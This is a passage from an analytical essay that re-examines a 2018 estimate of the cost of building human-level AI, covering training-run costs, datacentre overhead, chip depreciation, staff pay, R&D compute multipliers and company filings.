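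If costs had grown 3.5 times a year from Grok 4 onwards, the largest run of November 2026 would cost about $2.6 billion. Jeetu Patel, the president of Cisco, put the cost of training a frontier model at $3–5 billion, according to *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时* in 华尔街见闻. Patel gave no method, and Cisco sells networking equipment to the companies doing the spending, so his figure deserves little weight.

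Developers can afford a billion-dollar run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The forecast of $1 billion by the start of 2027 therefore looks about right and may well have come true already, but no public estimate of a particular run confirms it.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million left out

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 and reported that training the model had cost about $5.6 million. Many people took this to mean that a leading model now cost only a few million dollars and that American companies had been wasting their money.

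DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million is the price of renting chips for the final run. DeepSeek counted about 2.8 million chip-hours and assumed a price of $2 for each. The run used 2,048 H800s, so it would have taken about 57 days. Buying the cluster would have cost far more. If an H800 costs as much as an H100, the chips alone would cost $50–60 million and the complete cluster $100–130 million.

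DeepSeek's report stated that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries. Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up about 23% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two other Chinese developers. If DeepSeek's share was similar, it spent roughly $25–45 million on computing to develop the model.

DeepSeek-V3 was still cheap when compared on equal terms. *Cost Stack* puts the cost of training Llama 3 405B, which Meta released five months earlier, at about $60 million, more than ten times DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million. But most of the apparent 140-fold saving over GPT-4 comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3's rental price with the $800 million purchase price of GPT-4's hardware.

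### Can the owner really use the rest of the cluster?

An amortised cost is fair only if the hardware is put to good use after the run. Cottier and colleagues charge a run for the chip-hours it uses, so no model's cost includes the value a cluster loses while idle. If a cluster is idle half the time, the true cost of each working hour is about twice what they calculate.

Some idleness is hard to avoid. A developer may not know when training is finished, because a problem discovered late can mean repeating part of the run. It can use the chips to serve customers, but demand varies through the day and won't fill a huge cluster overnight. It can sell the chips, but then it has to find a buyer and move the machines, and it may not get new ones in time for the next model. The resale price also depends on how profitable AI is, so a developer whose model fails because of a market downturn would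 be selling its chips when demand for them is low.

On the other hand, chips have sometimes held their value better than the method assumes. In Cottier and colleagues' price data, the A100 fell 17%, from $15,000 in 2020 to $12,500 in 2022, while their depreciation rate implies a fall of nearly half. These seem to be prices for new chips, and used ones would sell for less. The choice of rate doesn't matter much, though. When Cottier and colleagues more than doubled it, their cost estimates rose by only 30% on average, because faster depreciation also makes the hardware worth less when the run begins.

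Cottier and colleagues could check their method against reported costs for only two models. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, a 2022 language model, implies a cost of $1.98 million. Their rental estimate was $1.5 million and their amortised estimate was $700,000. For BLOOM, a model built by an international group of researchers, the final run's share of the project budget was about $1.2 million, compared with a rental estimate of $2 million and an amortised estimate of $800,000. The amortised estimate was too low both times, by a factor of nearly three for OPT-175B and 1.5 for BLOOM. Two small models are limited evidence, and the reported costs are rough, but an amortised figure such as GPT-4's $40 million is probably best read as the least the run could have cost a developer that kept its cluster busy.

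## What has to be paid for besides the chips?

A training chip needs a server to feed it data, a network to connect it to other chips, and a building that can supply power and carry away heat. The 2018 commenter accounted for everything outside the server by doubling the price of the machines. The $40 million amortised cost of GPT-4 excludes the building, its upkeep and staff pay.

### From the chip to the building

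For the leading models of 2015 to 2023, Cottier and colleagues found that chips made up on average 44% of the amortised cost of hardware and energy. The rest of the server, including ordinary processors, memory, the links between chips and the manufacturer's markup, made up 29%. The network between servers accounted for 17% and energy for about 9%. These shares are approximate because the researchers had prices for both the complete server and its chips for only three Nvidia models. They also assumed that networking is always 19% of a cluster's price, while a hardware expert they consulted put it at 10% to 20%.

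Outside the server, most of the cost comes from supplying power and removing heat. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet about two metres tall that holds 72 chips and draws over 100 kW, enough for 100 American homes. A cabinet in an ordinary datacentre draws about 10 kW, and fans and air conditioning can keep it cool. At ten times that density, air can't remove the heat fast enough. Liquid coolant has to flow through metal plates mounted on the chips and pass the heat to water, and large refrigeration units called chillers then release the heat outdoors.

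Electricity comes from the grid through dedicated substations, from gas turbines on the site, or often from both. Diesel generators take over when the main supply fails. Plans for one of the sites Amazon is building for Anthropic include 238 of these generators.

Engineers measure the power lost outside the computers by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power the whole facility draws divided by the power its IT equipment draws. A PUE of 1 would mean that every watt reached a computer. In its cost model, Epoch AI used an average PUE of 1.14 for datacentres built for AI, and it puts the ratio at about 1.4 at peak operation. The average determines the electricity bill, but the owner has to buy enough cooling and electrical equipment for the peak.

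Some power is also lost inside the IT equipment. At peak, a server draws 1.53 times as much power as its AI chips, and all the IT equipment together draws 1.14 times as much as the servers. Since the whole facility draws 1.4 times as much as the IT equipment, it draws 2.44 times as much as the AI chips. The chips in a 1 gigawatt (GW) facility therefore get only about 410 megawatts (MW). "A gigawatt datacentre" can mean sites of very different sizes, depending on whether the gigawatt refers to the whole facility, the IT equipment, the servers or only the chips.

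### Does the datacentre double the price?

The cost of a facility depends mainly on how much power it must deliver and how much heat it must remove. The overhead, h in the general formula, is therefore roughly the facility's cost per megawatt divided by the hardware's cost per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. It describes a database that uses satellite images and permits to track large sites. Of the $44 billion, $30 billion pays for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including land and construction labour. So h is about 0.47, compared with the commenter's value of 1.

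Other estimates mostly agree. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a 200 MW site costs $8.2 billion, including $2.2 billion for the facility and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports the manufacturer Foxconn's estimate for Nvidia's next generation of hardware, with about 3,557 cabinets at $9.1 million each. The bank analyst Stacy Rasgon gives a noticeably higher overhead in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

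| Estimate | Hardware | Everything else | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, per GW of server power | $30 billion | $14 billion | 47% |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, 200 MW site | $5.6 billion | $2.6 billion | 46% |
| Foxconn, 1 GW site | $32 billion | $15 billion | 45% |
| Rasgon, per cabinet | $3.4 million | $2.5 million | 74% |

Rasgon's figure may be higher because it counts the network as infrastructure, while Epoch AI counts it as hardware. Foxconn's estimate is the weakest of the four because it is a forecast reported second-hand.

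All four describe recent hardware. Nvidia rated the DGX-2 at up to 10 kW, so the commenter's 500 machines would have needed about 5 MW. At $14 million a megawatt, the facility would have cost $70 million, or 35% of the $200 million spent on machines. That percentage is lower than for a modern site because the DGX-2 cost $40,000 per kilowatt, compared with $30,000 for the hardware in Epoch AI's database.

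Even $70 million may be too high an estimate for the facility, since the DGX-2 didn't need liquid cooling. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives a construction cost of $8–12 million a megawatt in the United States, so a 5 MW facility would cost $40–60 million. But builders may charge more per megawatt for a site that small.

But the commenter's doubling also had to cover connections and electricity. A network at Cottier and colleagues' rate of 23% adds $46 million. Running the machines at full power for a year adds about $4 million at recent American industrial prices. With the $70 million facility, the extras come to $120 million, or 60% of the price of the machines, so the cluster costs $320 million instead of the $400 million that doubling gives. "At least double" was too strong, but an error of that size hardly matters in a Fermi estimate.

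The overhead percentage varies between companies. A company with cheap chips of its own, such as Google, still has to build the same power supply and cooling, so overhead makes up a larger percentage of its smaller bill.

### What a gigawatt costs for a year

In 2026 Epoch AI modelled the yearly cost of a typical American data center with 1 GW of IT equipment, filled with GB200 NVL72 cabinets and owned by a hyperscaler (a company such as Amazon or Microsoft that runs one of the largest clouds). *图解｜建造并运营一座数据中心有多“烧钱”？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, lists the results. The data center costs almost $38 billion up front, or $7.6 billion a year when spread over the working life of each part. Running it costs another $0.9 billion a year.

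| Item | Cost per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $5.02 billion | 59% |
| Facility | $1.39 billion | 16% |
| Network | $1.17 billion | 14% |
| Electricity | $594 million | 7% |
| Taxes | $143 million | 2% |
| Maintenance | $120 million | 1% |
| Site staff | $40 million | 0.5% |
| Substations, land and water | $39 million | 0.5% |

Most of the difference between the $38 billion and the $44 billion in Epoch AI's database comes from where Epoch AI measured the gigawatt. The database figure is per gigawatt of server power. The model's figure is per gigawatt of power for all IT equipment, including network switches, which take the total to 1.14 times the server power. Dividing $44 billion by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion. For the same reason, Epoch AI's estimate per gigawatt of total facility power is lower still, at about $30 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion is also per gigawatt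 of total facility power, so it is well above Epoch AI's equivalent estimate. Van Nieuwerburgh priced a newer cabinet, the GB300, at $4 million, while Epoch AI's cost a little over $3 million.

To turn an upfront price into a yearly one, Epoch AI multiplied it by a capital recovery factor:

capital recovery factor = r(1 + r)^n / ((1 + r)^n − 1)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders expect, and n is the number of years the asset lasts. The factor is the equal yearly payment, like a mortgage payment, that would pay off one dollar with interest by the time the asset wears out. Epoch AI's factors are 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the facility. A cost of capital of 8.5% would produce both if the hardware lasts five and a half years and the facility thirteen.

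The T/L term in the general formula divides the hardware's price by its lifespan, which leaves out interest. Over five and a half years, that gives a yearly cost of 0.18 of the price instead of 0.24, so the cost of capital adds nearly a third to the yearly cost of the hardware. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, used a lower rate of about 6% after inflation for large technology companies. A startup would have to pay more.

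Dividing the model's yearly costs by these factors gives upfront costs of roughly $21 billion for servers, $5 billion for the network and $11 billion for the facility. The facility adds about 42% to the price of the IT hardware, in line with most of the estimates above. But the commenter started from the price of servers alone. The network and facility add about three-quarters to that price, and five years of electricity would bring the addition to about 90%, so the commenter's rule works better for 2026 hardware than it did for the DGX-2.

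The facility costs about 42% as much as the IT hardware to buy, but only 22% as much per year, because it lasts longer than the chips. An overhead calculated from purchase prices is therefore too high to use in an amortised cost estimate.

The same method works for the commenter's cluster. The machines and network cost $246 million, which multiplied by 0.24 gives $59 million a year. The facility cost $70 million, which multiplied by 0.13 gives $9 million a year. Electricity, maintenance and other running costs add about $6 million. The total is roughly $75 million for a cluster-year, so a thousand attempts would cost $75 billion. Spreading the commenter's original $400 million over five years gave almost the same answer, $80 billion, because it overstated the overhead but left out interest.

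GPT-4's amortised cost, by contrast, needs to be adjusted upward. In Epoch AI's model, the items that Cottier and colleagues left out add about a quarter to the cost of the ones they included. If the proportions were similar for GPT-4, its cost would rise from $40 million to $50 million. The omitted items may also partly explain why rental prices gave higher totals than amortisation, since a cloud company has to recover the cost of its buildings.

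### Electricity and delay

Electricity is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI assumed that the site's equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average. With a PUE of 1.14, a site with 1 GW of IT equipment draws about 0.81 GW, or 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At 8.34 cents each, that is about $590 million. Rasgon's figure of $1.3 billion is more than twice as high because it is based on drawing a full gigawatt all year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even at Rasgon's figure, electricity is only about 14% of the yearly cost.

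Getting the electricity connected is a more serious problem than paying for it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100 MW American site worth about $10 billion over its life. Doubling the price of electricity reduced that value by $441 million, while opening a year late reduced it by $543 million. Most of the loss from delay comes from receiving revenue later. The loss would be larger if the chips sat in a warehouse, but they usually arrive near the end of construction. The researchers describe their revenue figures as much less certain than their cost figures, so the comparison is approximate.

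The commenter's 2018 estimate included a year of training but no time to build the site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American project takes about two years from approval to first operation. A company that wanted a thousand clusters within a year would have had to start building well before that year began.

### How long do the chips last?

The yearly cost depends heavily on how long the hardware stays in use. In Epoch AI's model, the total is $8.5 billion a year, but it rises to about $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. Doubling the price of electricity would add only $0.6 billion.

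Investors have been arguing about this lifespan since late 2025, because a technology company that expects its servers to last longer records a smaller expense each year and reports a higher profit. The largest cloud companies used to assume three or four years and now assume five or six, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026).

The investor Michael Burry, who bet against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". According to AMR Times, he argued that Nvidia releases new products every two or three years, so companies shouldn't be lengthening the assumed life of the old ones. He estimated that the companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

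Companies disagree about how long servers last. In early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of progress in AI. It also took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it was retiring early. In the same few weeks, Meta raised the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years.

Cooper doesn't think this is evidence of fraud. A company that plans to sell its servers after three years can reasonably use a different figure from one that plans to run them until they are worthless. A company that assumes too long a life will also have to report a loss later, as Amazon did. Nvidia and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, have defended lives of four to six years. Duprey (2026) reports in *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?* that CoreWeave cited five-year customer contracts and resale values of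 95% for older chips. Both companies profit when buyers believe that chips last, and a chip shortage can keep resale prices high for a while.

The chips can keep working for more than three years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google's cloud retired Nvidia's P100 nine years after its launch, and Microsoft's retired the V100, the chip in the DGX-2, after eight. Chips also rarely break down. An American supercomputing centre that tracked replacements changed 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year, although it replaced only six chips in all. The often-quoted failure rate of 9% a year is based on 220 interruptions from faulty chips and memory, which Meta recorded during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, and most such faults need only a restart.

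The accounting scholar Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that when computing gets cheaper quickly, an old chip loses value even if it still works perfectly, because a competitor can buy the same capacity for less. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has replied to critics that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. These claims can both be true, since software may slow the loss of value without stopping it.

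When a chip loses its value may matter more to the cost of training than how long the chip lasts. A company that spreads the price evenly over six years charges 17% of it to the first year, but at the rate Cottier and colleagues used, new hardware loses 28% of its value in that year. Developers like to train their largest models on the newest chips and move older chips to lighter work, so these training runs often use chips while they are losing value fastest. An equal yearly charge, such as the one the capital recovery factor gives, understates the cost of those runs.

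Phillips-Robins and colleagues assumed that owners replace their chips every four years. At a cost of capital of 8.5%, Epoch AI's site would then cost about $10 billion a year. Four to six years seems a sensible range for L, and three is a reasonable pessimistic case. Across the disputed range of three to seven years, the yearly cost varies by less than a factor of two.

### The people who build the model

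None of these figures includes the cost of the researchers and engineers who develop the model. Cottier and colleagues estimated that cost for GPT-3, GPT-4, OPT-175B and Gemini Ultra. When they counted company shares as well as salaries, staff made up 29–49% of the total development cost, which includes computing for experiments. Computing hardware made up 47–64%. Without company shares, staff made up between a fifth and a third.

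Much of the estimate of staff costs is guesswork. The researchers counted the contributors each developer had named, from 25 for GPT-3 to 941 for Gemini Ultra, and estimated how much of their time each had spent on the model. For most models they used a typical figure of 20%. They put typical pay, including stock and benefits, at $330,000 a year. Staff made up the largest share of total cost for Gemini Ultra, partly because its hardware was unusually cheap.

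Company accounts now offer better evidence. Epoch AI collected the figures that MiniMax and Z.ai published when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of the year. Staff therefore made up 25% of MiniMax's combined spending on staff and R&D compute, and 28% of Z.ai's. Both shares are slightly below Cottier and colleagues' range, even though the staff figures seem to cover all employees, not just researchers. Lower salaries in China may explain some of the difference.

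Epoch AI had only press reports for Anthropic and couldn't separate staff costs from other non-compute expenses. Together these came to about $2.9 billion in 2025, compared with $4.1 billion for R&D compute, so staff made up at most 41% of the total.

The 2018 estimate leaves out staff. For an ordinary developer, staff would add at least a third to the cost of computing and could nearly double it, which is as large a correction as the datacentre. But a developer doesn't need a new team for every attempt. A thousand researchers at $330,000 each would cost $330 million a year, less than 1% of the $75 billion that a thousand cluster-years would cost at 2018 prices. Staff matter much more in the commenter's cheapest scenario, where computing costs $4 billion a year. The same thousand researchers would add 8% to that, and a payroll on the scale of Anthropic's could add more than half.

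## How many training attempts does it take?

The commenter's guess of 1,000 attempts raised the 2018 estimate from $400 million to $400 billion. There was precedent for that many attempts. In 2016, two Google researchers trained 12,800 image-recognition networks in search of a better design. But those networks were tiny, and the commenter priced each attempt as a full year on a brain-sized cluster.

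A training attempt can be a full-size run, a small experiment or a restart, and these differ greatly in cost. A full-size run can fail or produce a model too disappointing to release, and the developer may then lose everything spent on it. A small experiment tests an idea on a model that may need a thousandth of the computing or less. In a restart, engineers resume a run from a saved copy of the model after a machine breaks or the training goes wrong. A count that includes restarts or small experiments can easily reach a thousand, but only a failed full-size run uses up a cluster-year.

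### Restarts are frequent and cheap

In its 2024 paper on Llama 3, Meta reported 466 interruptions of all kinds during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. The run still made useful progress more than 90% of the time because the software regularly saved the model's state, so training could resume from the latest copy. At $2 per chip-hour, those 54 days cost about $42 million, so the interruptions wasted at most about $4 million.

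Less experienced teams lose more time to restarts. When Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 A100s in late 2021, its engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in two months and replaced more than 100 machines. The lost time may partly explain why the run cost about a third more than Cottier and colleagues' rental estimate.

Training sometimes goes wrong even when the hardware works. Developers track a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its training data, which should fall steadily. While Google was training PaLM, a large language model from 2022, the loss jumped on about 20 occasions. Each time, the engineers went back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. If each jump wasted 300 steps, together they added about 2% to the 255,000-step run.

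In the general formula, these losses make each run longer or lower its utilisation, but they don't increase N. An allowance of 10% is probably enough for a skilled team, and 30% for a new one.

### How small runs replace large ones

Developers rarely need to repeat a full-size run, because small models can reveal how a large one will turn out. As computing grows, the loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. A developer can fit the curve to cheap runs and extend it to an expensive one. Here is an invented example:

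| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Fall from the previous run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.70 | |
| 10^21 | 2.50 | 0.20 |
| 10^22 | 2.34 | 0.16 |
| 10^25 | 2.03 (predicted) | |

The second fall is 80% of the first. If the pattern holds, the next three tenfold increases will lower the loss by 0.128, 0.102 and 0.082, which gives 2.03 at 10^25 FLOP. The same curve can be written as a formula, where C is the training compute:

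loss = 1.7 + (C/10^20)^−0.097

No amount of computing gets below 1.7, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The three small runs use 1.11 × 10^22 FLOP in total, about a thousandth of what the large run needs.

Three runs are too few in practice. If the loss at 10^22 had been 2.35 instead of 2.34, the prediction would have been 2.09, so an error in a small run becomes six times larger in the forecast. Developers therefore fit their curves to many runs. For a 2022 study of how to divide computing between a bigger model and more data, DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. It used the results to design Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed one four times its size trained with the same amount of computing.

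According to its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI similarly predicted the model's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. It made this prediction shortly after the large run began. It also used models with up to a thousandth of the computing to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems.

Developers can also use small runs to filter ideas. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 ideas, each at a thousandth of full size, which costs as much as one full-size run. Testing the best 50 at a fiftieth of full size costs the same again, and the best three then get full-size runs. The total cost is that of five full-size runs. At the commenter's price of $400 million per attempt, that is $2 billion, compared with $400 billion for testing all 1,000 ideas at full size.

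Developers also put up with mistakes they would fix if large runs were cheap. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, it tried to remove the questions used to test the model from the training data, but a bug left some in. OpenAI wrote that retraining would have cost too much, so it estimated the effect of the overlap instead. GPT-3's training run was about a hundredth the size of one of the commenter's attempts.

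### Large runs that disappointed

Full-size training runs do sometimes fail. In December 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for a project code-named Orion, which it hoped would become GPT-5, and that both had fallen short of what its researchers wanted. The newspaper put the computing cost of a six-month run at around half a billion dollars. OpenAI released Orion two months later as GPT-4.5.

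Meta had a similar experience with Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models. It announced Behemoth in April 2025, while the model was still training. By July, according to the *New York Times*, Meta had finished training it but delayed its release because it performed poorly in internal tests. Behemoth uses 288 billion parameters for each word or word-piece it processes. If Meta trained it on 30 trillion of these pieces, the run took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more compute than one of the commenter's attempts. At 35% utilisation and $2 an hour, that run would have cost roughly $80 million. Meta got some value from it by using Behemoth to help train a smaller model.

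Companies have little reason to announce failed training runs, so there have surely been more than are publicly known. But companies still have to pay for those runs, so a company's total spending on computing limits how many it can have had.

### What developers spend beyond the final run

Denain and Wu compared spending on final training runs with total spending on R&D compute at three companies. That total also covers experiments at various sizes, generating artificial training data, models the companies never release, and any abandoned full-size runs.

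The R&D figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the companies published when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs themselves. For most models, they converted Epoch AI's estimates of training compute to dollars, using the ranges for utilisation and rental price described earlier, and a range for training compute where it was uncertain. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges. In each repetition, all the models had the same rental price and shared the same draw for utilisation, because Denain and Wu regarded these as market conditions. An error in either one therefore affects all the models in the same direction and doesn't average out.

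A company pays for a model's development months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu matched each year's spending to the models released in the 12-month period that began one quarter later.

| Company | R&D compute | Period of spending | Models released | Share spent on final runs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | January–December 2024 | April 2024–March 2025 | 9.6% | 10 |
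| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024–September 2025 | January–December 2025 | 22.6% | 4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024–June 2025 | October 2024–September 2025 | 12.3% | 8 |

The multiplier is 1 divided by the final runs' share of R&D compute spending. It gives total R&D compute spending per dollar spent on final runs, so it can replace N in the general formula. With multipliers of 4 to 10, the commenter's $400 million cluster gives a total of $1.6–4 billion instead of $400 billion. At the corrected price of about $75 million for a cluster-year, the total is $300–750 million.

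With a multiplier of 10, OpenAI could have made one attempt at each model after many experiments, or several attempts after fewer experiments, so the multiplier isn't a count of attempts. But OpenAI's compute budget was too small for anything like a thousand full-size attempts. For GPT-4.5's final run, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million. If OpenAI had spent its whole R&D compute budget for 2024 on runs of that size, it could have paid for 13.

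### How far to trust the multipliers

Three companies are a small sample, and each share is uncertain. OpenAI's share depends mostly on the estimated cost of the GPT-4.5 training run, which ranges from $130 million with all three inputs at their low ends to $1.2 billion with all three at their high ends. GPT-4.5 alone could therefore account for 3% to 24% of OpenAI's R&D compute, though the extremes are unlikely because all three inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction.

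The $5 billion is also partly guesswork. It rests on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and recorded another $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research compute. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share spent on final runs would fall to 8%, a change that barely matters here.

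MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model. Denain and Wu thought its final run most likely cost about $18 million, with a range of $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6% to 12.2%. The 12.2% figure is too low for the company's other models, because the R&D total still includes spending on Hailuo experiments. Hailuo brought in about a third of the company's revenue. If it also used a third of the R&D compute, the share for the other models would be about 18%.

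The spending figures for MiniMax are also inconsistent. Denain and Wu give $141 million for twelve months, but the accounts Epoch AI collected show $142 million for just the last nine. If the second figure is right, the twelve-month total must be higher and the share spent on final runs lower.

Timing may be the largest source of error for Z.ai. Of its $216 million, about $33 million fell in the second half of 2024 and $183 million in the first half of 2025, so the choice of months makes a big difference. If Z.ai paid for its models two quarters before their release instead of one, the matching twelve months would include much less of the 2025 spending, and the share would rise from 12% to nearly 20%. However, the $216 million covers only computing services bought from other companies. Z.ai also has some equipment of its own, and including it would lower the share.

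Denain and Wu also give inconsistent ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. The lower range would make this stage more expensive and so increase the share spent on final runs.

All these shares are of dollars spent rather than operations performed. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs crash and machines sit idle while researchers decide what to try next. If OpenAI's other work had half the utilisation of its final runs, the company would have performed about six times as many operations in total as the final runs needed, while paying ten times as much. Dollars are the right measure for a cost estimate, but multiplying a model's training FLOP by ten would overstate the total computing used to develop it.

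None of these problems brings the multiplier anywhere near a thousand. A multiplier of 4 to 10 seems reasonable for companies that already know roughly what they are building, and it could be higher at the frontier. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The final run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. If OpenAI's final runs for 2025 cost the same in total as those for 2024, its multiplier would have risen to nearly 20.

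### What Anthropic's filing adds

Denain and Wu hoped to extend their comparison when OpenAI, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and Anthropic listed their shares. Anthropic's listing documents, published in October 2026, show that it spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that $5.6 billion of this was spent in the second quarter and that compute was the company's largest operating expense.

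These figures can't provide a fourth multiplier because they combine the cost of training new models with the cost of serving customers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO*. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, so the $4.1 billion for R&D made up about 60% of its compute spending. R&D's share has probably fallen since, because revenue has grown much faster than spending on compute. Even a reliable figure for R&D would have to be divided between experiments and final runs.

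The filing sets another upper limit on the number of runs. If Anthropic had served no customers and run no experiments, $8.9 billion would have paid for about 18 runs the size of Grok 4's. The limit was lower when the company was smaller. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that the total for 2023 was $433 million, enough to rent the chips for between four and seven runs the size of GPT-4's.

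### Do followers need fewer experiments?

If most of the money is spent finding out what works, a company that already knows could save most of it. Based on OpenAI's 2024 figures, a competitor that somehow skipped every experiment and repeated only the final training runs would have spent $480 million instead of $5 billion.

Denain and Wu describe several ways to learn from the leaders. A follower can read published papers and pick up rumours. It can also study how a leading model behaves to work out how the developer built it, or train its own model on the leading model's answers, which is called distillation. Just knowing that something is possible also helps, because a follower can then concentrate on that one approach.

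If followers save on experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their R&D compute than of a leader's. MiniMax fits, with a share more than twice OpenAI's. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Testers at Andon Labs found that one of Z.ai's models often identified itself as Claude, which might suggest distillation there too, but the model could have picked this up from AI-written text on the web. Denain and Wu called the evidence inconclusive.

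It looks even weaker because much of the gap between MiniMax and OpenAI comes from Hailuo, a video model, and Claude's text answers would have been little help in building it.

The shares may also be a poor test of the idea. A follower could save a great deal and still spend 90% of its budget on experiments if it trained small models and tried many variations. MiniMax and Z.ai spent 23 to 35 times less on R&D compute than OpenAI, but nobody has worked out how much of that difference comes from copying and how much from building smaller and less capable models. Measuring the saving would require comparing what a leader and a follower each spent to reach the same ability.

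For the 2018 estimate, this means the first developer of human-level AI should expect to pay more than later ones. A multiplier of 4 might suit a company repeating another's work. The first developer's multiplier is harder to guess because no one has built human-level AI yet.

### The case for a large number

Every model in Denain and Wu's comparison is a language model or another kind of system that developers already knew how to build. Most were successful products, but none was human-level AI, so by the commenter's standard they were all failed attempts. The multipliers measure the cost of producing the next model in a familiar series, but human-level AI might need a method that nobody has found.

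Scaling laws help less with a new method. A curve fitted to one way of training doesn't apply to another, so the developer has to start again with small runs. The loss also only roughly reflects the abilities people care about. A model can get slightly better at predicting text and suddenly manage a task it used to fail, or it can improve steadily without gaining the ability its developer wanted. Developers who use small experiments to choose between ideas will also reject any idea that works only at full size.

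Small experiments are harder to use in the commenter's own example, a robot that learns by acting in the world for a year, because a smaller computer doesn't shorten the year. Developers could use a cheaper machine or a simulation, but each test will still be slow if the results show only after long experience.

If small experiments reveal nothing and each full-size attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a thousand attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and a developer would need about 3,000 to be 95% sure of one. The commenter's number would then be reasonable, or even low. But this assumes that developers learn nothing from one failure that helps with the next attempt, and in engineering they usually do. When OpenAI shifted from ever-larger pretraining to reinforcement learning, a fairly large change of method, it seems to have done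 more experiments and a smaller final training run.

One could also count attempts across the whole field. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, which is within about a factor of three of the compute in the commenter's attempt. Including unreleased runs and later models might bring the total to a hundred or more. On this view, the field has been working through the commenter's thousand trials since about 2022, and the company that succeeds will have benefited a good deal from others' failed attempts.

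That company won't have to pay for them, though, and the older failures were cheap. With costs growing 2.4 to 3.5 times a year, a developer that had paid for one record-sized run every year would have spent only 40% to 70% as much on all its earlier runs combined as on the latest one.

In the 2018 essay, Garfinkel also raised the possibility that progress depends less on the best-funded projects, the only ones in OpenAI's data, than on how much computing a typical talented researcher can use. If so, the number of people able to try ideas at a moderate size would matter more than the number of full-size attempts. The cost of finding the method would then be spread across many organizations, including universities and companies that never train a record-sized model, and no single developer's R&D multiplier would include all of it.

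## How fast has computing become cheaper?

The commenter brought $400 billion down to $40 billion by assuming that the price of computing would fall tenfold in a decade. That is a price cut of 21% a year, or 26% more computing for each dollar. (Both percentages describe the same change, and mixing them up makes some published rates look further apart than they are.)

### What the record showed in 2018

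AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several long histories of computer prices. Computing per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter-century, and FLOP/s per dollar had grown tenfold every 7.7 years since the 1940s. But progress later seemed to have slowed. Grace (2017) found that a tenfold improvement was taking more like twelve years, but warned that the price data were "a real mess".

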